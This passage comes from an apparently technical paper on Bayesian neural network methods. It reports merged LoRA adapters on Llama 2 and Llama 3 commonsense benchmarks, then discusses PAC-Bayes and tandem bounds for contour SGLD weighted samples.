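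Their merging method also works outside the theory. They fine-tuned the language models Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion) by training small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) with a noisy optimizer. The best single adapter averaged 78.7% accuracy on eight commonsense benchmarks for Llama 2 and 85.3% for Llama 3. Merging eight adapters raised these averages to 82.7% and 87.3%. The merged adapter is a single matrix, so prediction takes no longer than with one adapter. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble that averages the eight models' predictions.

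### Contour-weighted samples

For contour SGLD, the earlier theorem about weighted averages of bounded functions implies that the weighted prediction approaches the posterior predictive, apart from errors caused by fixed settings. The theorem doesn't establish how accurate the posterior predictive is, and the literature seems to have no test-error theorem specific to contour weights.

Combining two existing results gives a partial substitute. A network's test error rate is a bounded function of its weights, so by the convergence theorem, the weighted average of the members' test errors approaches the average test error under the exact Gibbs posterior. PAC-Bayes bounds limit that posterior average, and the error of the posterior's majority vote is at most twice as large. The constants in the convergence theorem are unknown, so this gives no numerical bound. The bound would also be weak at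 the temperature of 0.01 used in the contour experiments on images, because the KL divergence is large there.

With held-out data, the tandem bound applies to any weights. Contour weights come from the training run, so they can serve as the prior over the members, which makes the KL term zero. Uneven weights raise the probability that two independent draws pick the same network. This probability is 1/K_eff, where K_eff is the effective sample size under the weighting. If every member errs on 10% of examples, these repeated draws alone add 0.4/K_eff to the bound. With K_eff = 5, which can happen with 1,000 saved networks and 200 bins, the bound can't fall below 0.08.
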